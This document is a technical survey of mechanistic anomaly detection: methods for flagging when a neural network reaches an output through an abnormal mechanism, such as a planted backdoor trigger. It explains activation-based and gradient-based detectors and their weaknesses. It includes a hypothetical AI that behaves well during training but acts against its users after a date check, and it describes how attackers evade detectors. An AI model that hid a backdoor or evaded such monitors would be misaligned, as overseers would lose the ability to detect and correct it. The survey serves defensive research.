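# Detecting abnormal model behaviour from local computation or from activations

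## What does it mean for a model to give a normal answer for an abnormal reason?

An image classifier can label a photograph "aeroplane" because the photograph has wings in it. It can also give that label because someone interfered with its training so that a small checkerboard pasted onto any picture, even one of a frog, triggers "aeroplane". A person who looks at the frog will catch the mistake, but nobody looks at most of the pictures that a working classifier handles, and if the checkerboard is on a photograph of a real aeroplane, the label is correct. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) introduces the problem with this example. We can often check whether an answer is right, but we have no comparable way to check whether the model produced it in the usual way. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to provide one by flagging outputs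 whose internal mechanisms differ from those at work on inputs that the user already trusts.

### Terms

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before, combines them using stored weights, and passes the results through a simple non-linear function. The numbers a layer computes for a given input are its activations. They change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

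We can instead measure local computation, which is how the output or a later layer responds to small changes in the input, activations or weights at one particular input. For a single output number, the gradient lists how fast it changes as each input number changes. The Jacobian is a matrix of these rates for many outputs.

Suppose a toy network computes max(w, c), where w measures how wing-like a picture is and c how checkerboard-like. A picture with w = 1 and c = 0 and a picture with w = 0 and c = 1 both give an output of 1, but their activations differ, (1, 0) against (0, 1). The gradients, which describe the local computation, differ too. When the wings are present, a small change in w changes the output and a small change in c does not, and the reverse is true when the checkerboard is present. In this toy network, either measurement is enough to tell the pictures apart. A real network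 has thousands of unlabelled activations in a layer, and most of the variation among them has nothing to do with triggers, so it is unclear whether activations or local computation will show the difference more clearly.

The checkerboard is a trigger, and the behaviour it sets off is a backdoor, or trojan. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines a backdoor as a modification to a model that makes it behave differently on inputs that activate a secret trigger. Most experiments in this field use backdoors because researchers can plant them and then know exactly which inputs are abnormal, while nobody can reliably obtain a model that reasons deceptively of its own accord.

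A detector compares new, untrusted inputs with a trusted set, which is a collection of examples on which the defender takes the model to behave normally. The trusted set defines what "normal" means, so the defender has to trust the mechanisms behind the outputs as well as the outputs. An online detector scores each untrusted input as it arrives, using only the trusted set. An offline detector has the whole unlabelled test batch, so it can also use similarities among the abnormal inputs. Offline scores tend to be better for that reason, but they don't help where a single failure would be a disaster, because the failure will have happened by the time the batch is complete.

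The usual measure of a detector's quality is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random abnormal case gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. AUROC doesn't determine what score should raise an alarm. Keenan and colleagues mention one option, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of the trusted examples. If one input in 10,000 carries a trigger, that threshold raises about 500 false alarms for every trigger it could catch, even if the detector has a good AUROC.

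### Christiano's formulation

Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, a group that works on the theory of AI alignment, first stated the problem in general form in 2022, in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. "ELK" stands for eliciting latent knowledge, which means extracting information that a model has computed but that its outputs do not reveal. In Christiano's example, several cameras point at a diamond in a vault, and a machine-learning system predicts very accurately what they will show over the next hour. When the system predicts that the diamond will stay on camera, the owner wants to know whether that is because it will stay in the vault or because somebody will have tampered with the cameras or left a fake.

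The proposal is to start from cases known to be free of tampering and explain, in terms of the model's weights and inputs, why the model predicts a steady picture of a diamond in those cases. Saying that training rewarded accurate predictions does not help, because that is true of every prediction. For a model that simulates physics, the explanation might be that the cameras pick up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms, so the picture stays the same.

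Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The predicted picture is unchanged, but the explanation for it fails because the arrangement of atoms was not stable. It fails even if the fake is a perfect replica, atom for atom. The atoms normally stay put because small disturbances are too weak to move them, but here someone engineered an enormous disturbance that left everything looking the same. Christiano suspects that a robber cannot steal the diamond and still have it appear "for the normal reason", and is willing to define not stealing it in those terms.

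In general, we have a function f that turns an input into a number. This function combines the AI model with some property of its output, such as whether the model predicts that the diamond in the vault will look safe. We also have a clean dataset D, on which f(x) varies about its mean, E[f], and a new input x\*. We want to know how much of the deviation f(x\*) − E[f] comes from the reasons that explain the variation on D, and how much comes from something new.

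Suppose f is the classifier's score for "aeroplane", with a mean of 1 over the clean photographs and a value of 9 on the new one. If wings and tails, which also change the score on D, account for nearly all of the 8-point difference, the label is normal. If they account for only 1 point and the other 7 come from something that did not affect the score on D, the label is an anomaly, whatever the picture looks like.

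Dividing up the 8 points is the hard part. ARC sketches a possible method for an idealised case where the diamond can look safe in N separate ways, with probabilities p₁ to p_N on D. Nobody knows which of these ways are bad, but if the defender has prepared D carefully, the bad ones should have a total probability of at most some small ε. Any set of ways that covers at least 1 − ε of the total probability could therefore be the complete set of good ones. The defender treats a new input as abnormal if even one of these candidate sets fails to explain the effect.

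Suppose the diamond looks safe by daylight in 60% of cases, by lamplight in 39% and through a sensor fault in 1%, and let ε be 2%. Every candidate set must include daylight and lamplight, because dropping either one reduces coverage to far below 98%. A set can leave out the fault, because the other two cover 99% of cases. The rule therefore flags an input that only a fault explains and passes the rest. It would also flag a legitimate way of looking safe that made up only 1% of the data. A more serious form of this weakness is discussed below.

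### Unusual inputs and unusual handling

Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, whereas Christiano asks how f processes the input. A model may process an innocuous input in an unusual way, and it may also handle a strange input as it
 usually would.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one of a kind that the model was not trained on. It may show a familiar class in an unfamiliar style, such as a cartoon cat given to a classifier of photographs, or it may belong to a class that the model has no label for. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then gave it dogs. Since nothing in its training required it to tell dogs from cats, the activations for the two overlapped heavily. A detector that measured how far activations lay from those of the training images separated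 dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. Li and colleagues count this as a failure, and it is one if the goal is to find unfamiliar inputs. But the network may well have processed the dogs with the mechanism it uses for cats, in which case there was no abnormal mechanism to find.

Mark Xu, who worked on the idea with Christiano at ARC, gave a cleaner example in a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan. A model that has learned to add receives two numbers larger than any in its training data. If it adds them by the same algorithm it used in training, that should not count as an anomaly. In an opposite example from the same conversation, an AI system checks the date before every action, behaves well if fewer than 50 days have passed, and otherwise acts against its users. Its input on day 50 may look like any other day's, but the explanation of its good behaviour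 in training included the step "this check always comes out true", which is now false.

A checkerboard that triggers a backdoor also makes the picture look odd, so a detector that catches it may be responding only to the odd appearance. A good score on such a test is weaker evidence that the detector picks up abnormal mechanisms than the same score on a test where normal and abnormal inputs look alike.

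### Judging one input and judging a whole model

People use "backdoor detection" to mean two different tasks. In run-time detection, the defender has the model and one input, and must decide whether that input triggers a backdoor. In model inspection, the defender has only the model, and must decide whether it contains a backdoor. Christiano expected run-time detection to be "radically easier", since the defender sees the attack.

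In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir built backdoors into models using digital signatures, which let a key-holder prove authorship of a message. For someone who sees only the model's outputs, it is computationally infeasible to find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. A defender monitoring the model at run time does not have to search for such an input, because the attacker supplies it when using the backdoor.

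Christiano and colleagues formalised run-time detection as a game. An attacker picks a distribution of inputs and an original function f. A trigger x\* is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker next produces a backdoored function f\* that disagrees with f on x\* and on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with the trigger, and must decide which. The trigger has to be random because, if the attacker could choose it, the defender could not distinguish a backdoored function from an ordinary one that happened to be exceptional at that point.

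With unlimited computing power, the defender wins almost surely if and only if ε shrinks faster than one over the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that functions of the given kind can label in every possible combination. The winning strategy doesn't examine the function's internals. It predicts the label of the suspect input from randomly drawn examples, repeats this many times, takes a majority vote, and raises the alarm if the vote contradicts the function. Large networks have enormous VC dimensions, so the guarantee covers only backdoors that fire extremely rarely. Seeing the attack helps the defender a great deal, but the same paper proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no computationally efficient strategy works for all circuits of polynomial size, a class broad enough to include most things one would want to compute.

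Model inspection has had more funding than run-time detection. TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence community's research agency ran from 2020, concentrated on inspection because organisations often take their models from outside suppliers and cannot examine the training data. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the parameters without running the model. It is fast but works much less well on large, complex models. Trigger inversion reconstructs an input that would set off the backdoor. It did better in the programme's competitions but needs far more computation. Reese and colleagues regard these traditional methods as obsolete for large language models, because there are too many possible text inputs and a trigger can be an abstract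 concept. These problems don't apply to run-time detection, which doesn't need to find the trigger, but it gives no warning until a trigger appears in an input.

### No agreed definition of a reason

The terms "reason" and "mechanism", as used so far, have no agreed formal definition. Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels (2024), in a post proposing experiments in this area, write that there is no generally accepted formal definition of an anomalous mechanism, and that finding one is arguably the biggest part of the problem. ARC has tried to build one from heuristic explanations, which are arguments about a network's behaviour that fall short of proof. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by a member of the group, reports that nobody has managed to turn the hope behind this work into a mathematically well-defined conjecture.

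One difficulty is knowing where one mechanism stops and another starts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that the leading tools for decomposing networks identify which features are active on an input, whereas the network's parameters implement mechanisms. This is some reason to look at local computation, which depends directly on the parameters, but it is not yet evidence that doing so works better.

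Even in a case that looks clear, it can be hard to tell whether a model gave the right answer for an abnormal reason. A reader of Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels's post suggested a test in which a language model has to add 78 and 92. One prompt simply asks the question. Another includes a string of nonsense, optimised so that the model answers "170" whatever the sum. Both prompts yield the right answer. The reply pointed out that when the answer is correct, it may be hard to know how far the abnormal mechanism is present, because the model could still be doing the addition. The same doubt applies to the checkerboard on the real aeroplane.

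So researchers use two stand-ins. To pose the question, they replace "abnormal reason" with a label they control, such as whether a trigger is present or, in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025), which persona is asking. They then answer it by replacing "the mechanism was different" with a quantity they can compute, such as a distance between activations or a mismatch between gradients. Jenner and colleagues accept that all the available benchmarks might be poor proxies for the cases people worry about, and that it might be hard to find out whether they are. Christiano suggested a more natural test, using mechanisms that nobody planted. For example, a fictional character may get a fact wrong because the model lacks the fact, or because the story requires the character to be ignorant of it.

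### Abnormal does not mean bad

The main objection to the whole approach is that it may, as Christiano puts it, work too well, flagging harmless events along with tampering. The diamond can appear safe for three reasons: nobody tries to steal it, somebody tries and a clever defence stops them, or somebody tampers with the sensors. If the clean dataset contains no attempted robberies, a successful defence is as new as successful tampering, and a detector that is good at spotting new reasons will flag both.

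The size of this problem depends on where the new inputs come from. If they come from the same source as the trusted ones, Xu argued in the interview with Filan, the problem is small. After a million clean examples, a mechanism that has never appeared should turn up about once in a million further cases, so a detector can flag every one. The problem becomes serious when the world changes, because a detector that flags the 50-day check for having a constant value throughout training must also flag the first time the model processes the date 2024.

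The opposite error is to miss a bad reason because it counts as normal, which only means that the model also relies on it in the trusted set. Reese and colleagues found that models often pick up exploitable shortcuts without any attacker. Their example is always associating cows with grassy backgrounds. If every cow in the trusted set stands on grass, then grass is a normal reason for the answer "cow", and no comparison with that set will expose it.

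Christiano answers the main objection by proposing two sensors. With only one, the objection can't be answered, because "the normal reason for the camera's picture" could refer to any point on the causal path to the picture, from the absence of thieves to the light entering the lens. In Xu's phrase, the owner wants the diamond to appear on camera for the normal reason but to be there for any reason. A second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond, helps to identify the right point, which is where the causal histories of the two readings meet.

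In Xu's example, the diamond is present in half of the training cases, so each sensor reports it half the time. If the sensors were independent, both would report it in a quarter of the cases. Instead, both report it in half of them, because the diamond causes both reports. An explanation that covers, say, 99.9% of what happened in training must therefore include the link from the diamond to the agreement between the sensors, but it can leave out any link from tampering to that agreement, since both sensors rarely went wrong together.

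On a new input, one then searches for an explanation that still covers the training data and accounts for each reading on its own, but accounts for as little as possible of the agreement between them. If a novel defence has saved the diamond, the explanation has to include the defence to account for the camera reading. The diamond's presence then explains why the readings agree, so the method does not flag the input. If a robber has faked both readings, the explanation can include each fake without explaining why they agree, and the method flags the input.

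The procedure is ingenious, but it relies on an explanation that accounts for "the camera shows a diamond" and for "the plate registers a diamond" without thereby accounting for "both do". Xu granted that this sounds absurd. The hope was that the right notion of explanation would not require drawing even such obvious inferences, but nobody has defined that notion. In 2022 Christiano had mostly set the idea aside until the details of explanations were settled. Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) still endorses the basic intuition, but reports that the group has spent little time on it recently because finding explanations at all is the more likely bottleneck. The detectors that researchers have built do not include any such procedure, so when one raises an alarm, it means that something is new, and somebody still has to find out whether it is bad.

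## How do detectors built on activations work?

A detector built on activations treats the activations in a layer as the coordinates of a point. If the layer has 4,096 activations, each input is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. The points for trusted inputs form a cloud, and a new input looks abnormal if its point lies outside that cloud. Detectors differ mainly in how they describe the cloud and what they count as outside it.

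### From recording to alarm

The designer first chooses where in the network to record. A language model computes separate activations for every token (a word or piece of a word), so the designer picks a token position as well as a layer. The last token of the prompt is a natural choice because the model computes the start of its answer there. Johnston and colleagues took most of their activations from the residual stream, the running total to which each part of the model adds its output.

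Later layers usually work better than early ones. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) got their best results on handwritten digits by using only the last hidden layer. They suggest that early layers, which respond to low-level features, mostly add noise. EleutherAI, a research group, found something similar in a language model trained to answer correctly when the prompt names Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it names Bob. On questions about city populations, the activations in layer 1 formed clusters unrelated to the name in the prompt, but by layer 16 the Alice and Bob prompts were clearly separated.

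The defender then runs the trusted inputs through the model and fits a description to the cloud of their activations. The detector scores each new input at each chosen layer. Since the best layer varies from task to task, Johnston and colleagues also combined the scores across layers. On one model's addition questions, this raised a detector's AUROC from 0.855, the average for individual layers, to 0.999.

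To set a threshold, the defender needs trusted examples that were not used for fitting, because examples used for fitting will lie closer to the fitted cloud than new ones. If trusted examples are scarce, the defender can split them repeatedly, each time fitting on one part and scoring the other, as *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) does. The 95th percentile of those scores can then serve as the threshold.

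Most of these detectors add little computation because they need only the single forward pass that the model makes anyway. Keenan and colleagues, whose own detector requires much more computation, suggest using an activation detector with a low threshold as a first stage to flag suspicious inputs for closer examination.

### Distance from the trusted mean

Suppose two activations each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on trusted inputs, with a correlation of 0.9, so that when one is high the other nearly always is too. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally far from the mean in the ordinary sense, but (1, 1) is typical and (1, −1) breaks the pattern. The Mahalanobis distance captures the difference. Its square is

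d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ),

where h is the new input's activation vector, μ is the trusted mean, and Σ is the trusted covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and how each pair varies together. For the point (1, 1) the formula gives (1 + 1 − 1.8)/0.19, or about 1.05. For (1, −1) it gives (1 + 1 + 1.8)/0.19 = 20.

The trusted data have a variance of 1.9 in the direction of (1, 1) but only 0.1 in the direction of (1, −1). Both points have a squared length of 2, and dividing that by the variance gives 1.05 for the first point and 20 for the second. A small step in a direction where trusted inputs hardly vary can therefore count for more than a large step in a direction where they vary a lot.

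Estimating Σ is the hard part. If there are fewer trusted examples than activations, the estimated matrix has no inverse, and the defender has to discard some directions. EleutherAI tried keeping only the principal components, the directions in which the trusted data vary most. This makes the estimate more stable but can discard evidence of an anomaly. In the example above, a detector that keeps only the (1, 1) direction gives the point (1, −1) a distance of zero. On the Alice and Bob models, keeping only the principal components did worse on average than using the full distance.

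A single cloud describes a classifier's activations poorly because different classes, such as aeroplanes and frogs, form separate clouds. The standard version (Lee and colleagues, 2018) gives each class its own mean but uses one covariance matrix for all of them, and scores an input by its distance to the nearest mean. It assumes that every class forms a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud of the same shape. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) showed that many image classifiers violate this assumption badly. In a high-dimensional Gaussian cloud, nearly all activation vectors from a class would have about the same length, but in these models the lengths vary widely within and between classes. As a result, the score largely tracked length. Images that produced short vectors passed as normal even if they didn't belong to a familiar class, which helps explain why the method often failed to flag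 black or other single-coloured images.

Müller and Hein's remedy is to divide each vector by its length before fitting anything, which leaves only its direction. In one of the worst-affected models, a measure of how much the classes' variances differed from the shared one fell from 0.26 to 0.12. Across 44 models, the change consistently improved the detection of unfamiliar images. However, it also makes (1, 1) and (5, 5) the same point, so the detector can no longer flag an input whose activations are abnormal only because they are unusually strong.

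The local outlier factor, which Breunig and colleagues introduced in 2000, does not assume that the trusted activations form a cloud of any particular shape. It stores these activations and finds the k nearest to the new point. The density around any point is one divided by its average distance to its k nearest neighbours. To keep this estimate steady, the method treats the distance to a neighbour as at least the distance from that neighbour to its own k-th nearest neighbour. The factor is the average density around the new point's neighbours divided by the density around the new point. A value near 1 means that the point is about as crowded as its neighbours, and a much larger value means that it is more isolated than they are.

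The local outlier factor divides the density around a point's neighbours by the density around the point itself, where density is roughly the inverse of the distance to nearby points. If the members of a trusted cluster lie about 0.1 apart, their density is about 10. A new point 0.5 away from them has a density of 2, so its factor is about 5. If another cluster's members lie about 1 apart, a new point 1 away from them has a factor of about 1, although it is farther from its neighbours. The factor would also flag a point halfway between two equally large clusters, even though that point's Mahalanobis distance from their joint mean would be zero. This makes the factor useful when the trusted set mixes several kinds of task. However, it relies on plain distances, which, as Chen and colleagues point out, distinguish near points from far ones less well as the number of dimensions grows.

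### Looking for a group

The best-known offline methods look for a group of similar abnormal inputs. Researchers designed them to clean training data that the defender suspects is poisoned, meaning that an attacker has added examples with a trigger and a false label. The defender has no trusted set to compare the training data with.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, take the activation vectors of the training examples with a given label, subtract their mean from each, and find the direction v along which the results vary most. Each example's score is the square of its component along v. The defender deletes the highest-scoring examples and retrains the model. This works because a small group whose mean differs from that of the other examples increases the variance in the direction of that difference. When Tran and colleagues added images of aeroplanes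 with a coloured trigger pixel to the examples labelled "bird", the largest singular value, which measures the spread along v, rose from 1,194 to 1,613, while the next largest rose only from 1,116 to 1,207.

Tran and colleagues proved that the method separates the two groups if the squared distance between their means is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned fraction and σ² bounds the variance of each group in any direction. The guarantee requires the means to be about 11σ apart when 5% of the examples are poisoned, and about 24σ apart when 1% are. They did not try to optimise the constant, but the required distance grows as the poisoned fraction shrinks. They attribute the large separation to training, which pushes the network to amplify a trigger because the trigger predicts the label by itself. The same method found nothing when applied to the raw pixels. It remains in use, and *Optimizing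 Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts it to models of program code.

Activation clustering, the method of Chen and colleagues, looks for poisoned training examples, such as stop signs with a sticker that are labelled as speed-limit signs. The model classifies a genuine speed-limit sign using the features of a speed-limit sign, but a poisoned one using the features of a stop sign plus the sticker. The defender reduces the last hidden layer's activations to a few dimensions and splits each label's examples into two clusters. The algorithm always returns two clusters, so the defender still has to decide whether either is poisoned. A very unequal split is suspicious, because clean labels tended to split into roughly equal halves, whereas poisoned examples almost always formed a smaller cluster of their own. A more direct check is to retrain the model without the suspect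 cluster and then use it to classify those examples. If it classifies them as stop signs, the speed-limit label depended on the sticker.

The spectral method can also miss a group that is shifted in a direction where ordinary inputs vary little. With the same two correlated activations, suppose 5% of the examples are poisoned and shifted by 4 units in the direction of (1, −1). The shift raises the variance in that direction by 0.05 × 0.95 × 16 = 0.76, from 0.1 to 0.86. The variance in the direction of (1, 1) is still larger, at 1.9, so the spectral method uses that direction and misses the poisoned examples.

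*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) solves this by first whitening the data, or rescaling every direction so that clean examples have a variance of 1 in all of them. In the example, the variance along (1, 1) becomes 1 and the variance along (1, −1) becomes 8.6, so the poisoned direction stands out. SPECTRE has no trusted set, so it estimates the clean covariance from the contaminated data with a method designed to withstand a minority of bad examples. In one test with 250 poisoned images, the trigger still worked 88% of the time after cleaning with the spectral method, and 0.1% of the time after cleaning with SPECTRE.

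The remaining question is how many directions to examine. SPECTRE uses a "quantum entropy" score, named after a term in the optimisation problem from which it comes:

τ = h̃ᵀ Q h̃ / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I)/(‖Σ̃‖ − 1)).

h̃ is the whitened activation vector, Σ̃ is the covariance of the whole whitened batch, ‖Σ̃‖ is its largest variance in any direction, I is the identity matrix and Tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries. Q gives a weight of 1 to a direction with no excess variance and e^α to the direction with the most. If α is 0, all directions count equally and the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by the number of dimensions. If α is infinite, only the direction with the most variance counts. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4, which gives that direction about 55 times the weight of one with no excess variance. With 250 poisoned images split between two different triggers,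 the method missed 30 at α = 4, 69 at α = 0 and 97 at infinite α.

Johnston and colleagues adapted the score to mechanistic anomaly detection, where a set of trusted data is available and abnormal inputs need not be rare. They whiten the test batch using the covariance of the trusted data, then look for directions in which the batch varies more than the trusted data.

### Correlations and paths

Attackers responded to these defences with triggers that differ from image to image. Ma and colleagues argue that such triggers make the mean activations of clean and triggered inputs hard to tell apart, and that Gaussian models fit poorly. Their detector, Beatrix, examines which features occur together. Each layer of an image network consists of channels, and each channel maps where a feature appears in the picture. For every pair of channels, Beatrix multiplies the two maps position by position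 and adds up the products. These sums form a table called a Gram matrix.

Suppose two channels each have the value 1 at 8 of 16 positions and 0 elsewhere. If we multiply their values at each position and add up the products, the sum is 8 when the channels are active at the same positions and 0 when they have no active positions in common. Each channel's average activation is the same in both cases, so a detector that used only averages could not tell them apart. Beatrix also repeats the calculation with the activations raised to higher powers, which emphasises the strongest ones. For each sum, it finds the median over clean images of the predicted class and the typical deviation from that median. It then scores a new input by how far its sums fall outside the resulting range. Medians are less sensitive than means to a few odd examples, so 30 clean images per class were enough. Against image-specific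 triggers, Beatrix reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms) of 91.1%, compared with 36.9% for the best earlier method.

Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics*, built an attack that is harder to detect, in which the trigger varies from image to image and works on only one class of picture. At each layer of the network, their detector, TED, sorts a stock of trusted images by their distance from the input and records the rank of the first one that belongs to the predicted class. For a normal aeroplane, the rank should be low at every layer. For a frog with a trigger that makes the network predict "aeroplane", the nearest images in the early layers are mostly other frogs, so the first aeroplane might be 200th in the list and move to the top only near the output. TED looks for outliers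 among these sequences of ranks. It uses ranks because distances in layers of different sizes are not comparable.

The trigger in this attack does nothing on a picture of the wrong class. Beatrix still flagged many of these harmless pictures with the trigger added: 47% in a set of small colour photographs and 63% in a set of traffic signs, but only 4% in a set of handwritten digits. TED flagged 4%, 1% and 1% respectively, and still caught every input on which the trigger worked. On the first two datasets, then, Beatrix was often detecting the trigger itself, while TED was detecting the trigger's effect on the answer, which is closer to what mechanistic anomaly detection needs.

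But TED depends on a conflict between what the input resembles in early layers and the label it ends up with. If the trigger is on a photograph of a real aeroplane and the label is "aeroplane", there is no conflict, and the ranks may stay low at every layer. TED is therefore poorly suited to cases where the answer is right and only the reason is abnormal. *TED-LaST* (2025) reports that attackers who know about TED can also distort the neighbourhoods it relies on. TED is weaker when trusted examples are scarce, and *TED++* (2025) modifies the ranking to cope with this.

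### The separability assumption

All these detectors, whether they use distances, directions of variance, Gram matrices or ranks, rely on the assumption that abnormal processing moves a model's activations further from the trusted activations than ordinary variation does. Chen and colleagues write that a difference in mechanism "should be evident in the network activations", and Johnston and colleagues use the same idea as their working hypothesis.

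Activations can also differ from the trusted ones for harmless reasons. In EleutherAI's experiment on city populations, the trusted questions were easy and the test questions were hard. At layer 16, the direction of greatest variance separated Alice from Bob, but the next direction separated the trusted questions from hard ones that the model was answering normally. A detector that measures distance from the trusted activations adds both effects.

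The assumption also fails when the activations of abnormal inputs stay inside the cloud of normal ones. Qi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* that attackers can cause this deliberately. Keenan and colleagues cite such results as a reason to look for evidence outside the activations.

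## How can a model's local computation be turned into an anomaly score?

A detector built on a model's local computation follows the same steps as one built on activations, but most of the design work goes into the measurement. A complete record of the network's responses is too large to use, and each way of shortening it loses different information.

### Four measurements

The Jacobian is the most complete of them. If one layer has activations a₁, a₂, … and a later layer has activations y₁, y₂, …, the entries of the Jacobian are

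J_ij = ∂y_i/∂a_j,

the rate at which y_i changes with a_j. For a single output number, the matrix reduces to the gradient.

A gradient shows how sensitive the output is to an activation but ignores how strong that activation was. Multiplying the two gives an attribution score for each activation:

a_j · ∂y/∂a_j.

An activation of 0 gets a score of 0, however sensitive the output is to it. The same product, calculated for pixels instead of activations, gives an attribution map of which parts of a picture contributed to the label. These maps can also help to inspect a whole model, as in *NeuronInspect* (2019), which looks for a label whose maps have unusual sparseness, smoothness and persistence.

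A per-input linear map describes the whole calculation on one input x as a matrix multiplication plus a constant:

y = A(x)x + b(x).

Both A and b depend on x, so the network as a whole is still non-linear. A(x) is the Jacobian in some networks, but not in the transformers used in today's language models.

The last measurement concerns the weights. The loss ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer that training tries to reduce, and its gradient with respect to the weights w is

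∇_w ℓ(x, ŷ; w).

At run time nobody has supplied the correct answer, so Keenan and colleagues set ŷ to the model's own prediction. The gradient then shows how much each weight matters to the answer that the model actually gave. To compare two inputs z and z′, the classical influence function combines their gradients as

−∇ℓ(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z′),

where H, the Hessian, records how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. H⁻¹ has much the same job here as Σ⁻¹ in the Mahalanobis distance: it rescales the directions before comparing anything.

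Suppose a classifier's score for "aeroplane" is u × wings + v × checkerboard, where u and v are weights. The gradient with respect to (u, v) points along (1, 0) for a picture with only wings and along (0, 1) for a picture with only the checkerboard. If we ignore the Hessian H, the dot product of the gradients is positive for two pictures with wings and zero for one picture of each kind, because changing the weight used for one picture doesn't affect the other's score. Inverting H is impractical in a large network, so Bayesian influence functions perturb the weights at random and measure whether the losses on two inputs rise and fall together. GradNorm, a detector of unfamiliar images, uses only the length of a weight gradient.

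### Networks made of linear pieces

In many image classifiers the only non-linear step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes a positive number on unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. At any given input, each unit is therefore either on or off. For a network with one hidden layer and no constant terms, we can write

y = W₂ D(x) W₁ x,

where W₁ and W₂ hold the weights and D(x) is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. A small change in x that does not switch any unit leaves D alone. Over the whole set of inputs with the same on/off pattern, called a linear region, the network is exactly the matrix W₂DW₁, and that matrix is its Jacobian. A deeper network has one such D for each layer, and constant terms in the layers add a constant b that also stays the same throughout the region.

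Suppose a network has two hidden units, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂), and outputs their sum. At (2, 1) both units are on, so the output is 2x₁ = 4 and the Jacobian is (2, 0). At (1, 3) only the second unit is on, so the output is x₁ + x₂ = 4 and the Jacobian is (1, 1). The Jacobian therefore distinguishes two calculations that give the same output. At (3, 1) both units are on and the output is 6, but the Jacobian is still (2, 0). A detector that used only the Jacobian could not distinguish (3, 1) from (2, 1), because the Jacobian changes only when a unit switches on or off.

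In this example, multiplying the Jacobian by the input gives the output: (2, 0) · (2, 1) = 4 and (1, 1) · (1, 3) = 4. Mohan and colleagues used this property in 2019 to interpret image-denoising networks that had no constant terms. For any one picture, the Jacobian fully described how the network produced its output.

### How far this carries over to transformers

Transformers do not divide their inputs into linear regions, because they use smooth functions in place of ReLUs, divide each vector by a measure of its size, and use attention to compute how much each token contributes to the others. The Jacobian therefore changes continuously with the input, and multiplying it by the input does not give the output.

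One common smooth function is Swish, x · sigmoid(x), where the sigmoid maps any number to between 0 and 1. At x = 2, Swish equals 2 × 0.881 = 1.76. Its slope there is 1.09, because the sigmoid also grows with x, so slope times input gives 2.18, which is too high. If we instead treat the sigmoid as a constant 0.881, the slope is 0.881, and slope times input equals Swish's value of 1.76.

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, applied this trick throughout a transformer. For a given prompt, Golden froze the non-linear factor in each activation function, the divisor in each normalisation step and the attention weights, and then computed the Jacobian of what remained. The result is one matrix J⁺ for each input token, and together they satisfy

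y = Σ_i J⁺_i x_i,

where x_i is the vector that represents token i. In models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, the sum matched the real output with a relative error of about one part in a million at standard numerical precision. The ordinary Jacobian did not reproduce it.

The map is exact only for the prompt on which Golden computed it. Golden says the map would be extremely different even for a nearby input, because the function is so strongly curved. The map also leaves out part of what a Jacobian measures, because it treats the attention weights as constants when they would change if a word in the prompt changed. In a ReLU network without constant terms, a single matrix both reproduces the output and predicts the response to small changes. A transformer needs a different matrix for each, so the designer of a detector has to choose between them.

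A few directions account for most of what each matrix in Golden's maps does. This is the maps' most promising property for detection, because a short summary of each matrix might be enough. The directions also have recognisable content. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", many of the leading directions in the later layers corresponded to words such as "bridge", "highway" and "Golden". Golden suggests searching the directions for signs of bias, misinformation or toxic content, but does not use them to compare normal with abnormal inputs.

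### Attribution patching

The gradient-based features that researchers have tested most on language models come from a method for locating the parts of a model responsible for an answer. Activation patching replaces one component's activation with its value from another prompt and directly measures how much the output changes. Each replacement needs its own forward pass (a run of the model from input to output). *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single 1,024-token prompt in a model with 70 billion parameters.

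Attribution patching estimates all of these effects at once. Let L(a) be the output number of interest as a function of one component's activation vector a, with everything else left as it was. If a′ is the replacement, the first-order Taylor approximation is

L(a′) ≈ L(a) + (a′ − a) · ∇L(a),

so the estimated effect of the replacement is

L(a′) − L(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∇L(a).

Suppose a head's activation is (2, 0), the replacement is (1, 1) and the gradient is (0.5, −0.3). The replacement changes the activation by (−1, 1), so the estimated effect is (−1)(0.5) + (1)(−0.3) = −0.8. Gradient times activation is the special case in which the replacement is zero, with the sign reversed. In this example, a replacement of (0, 0) gives an estimate of −1.0, and the gradient-times-activation scores sum to 1.0.

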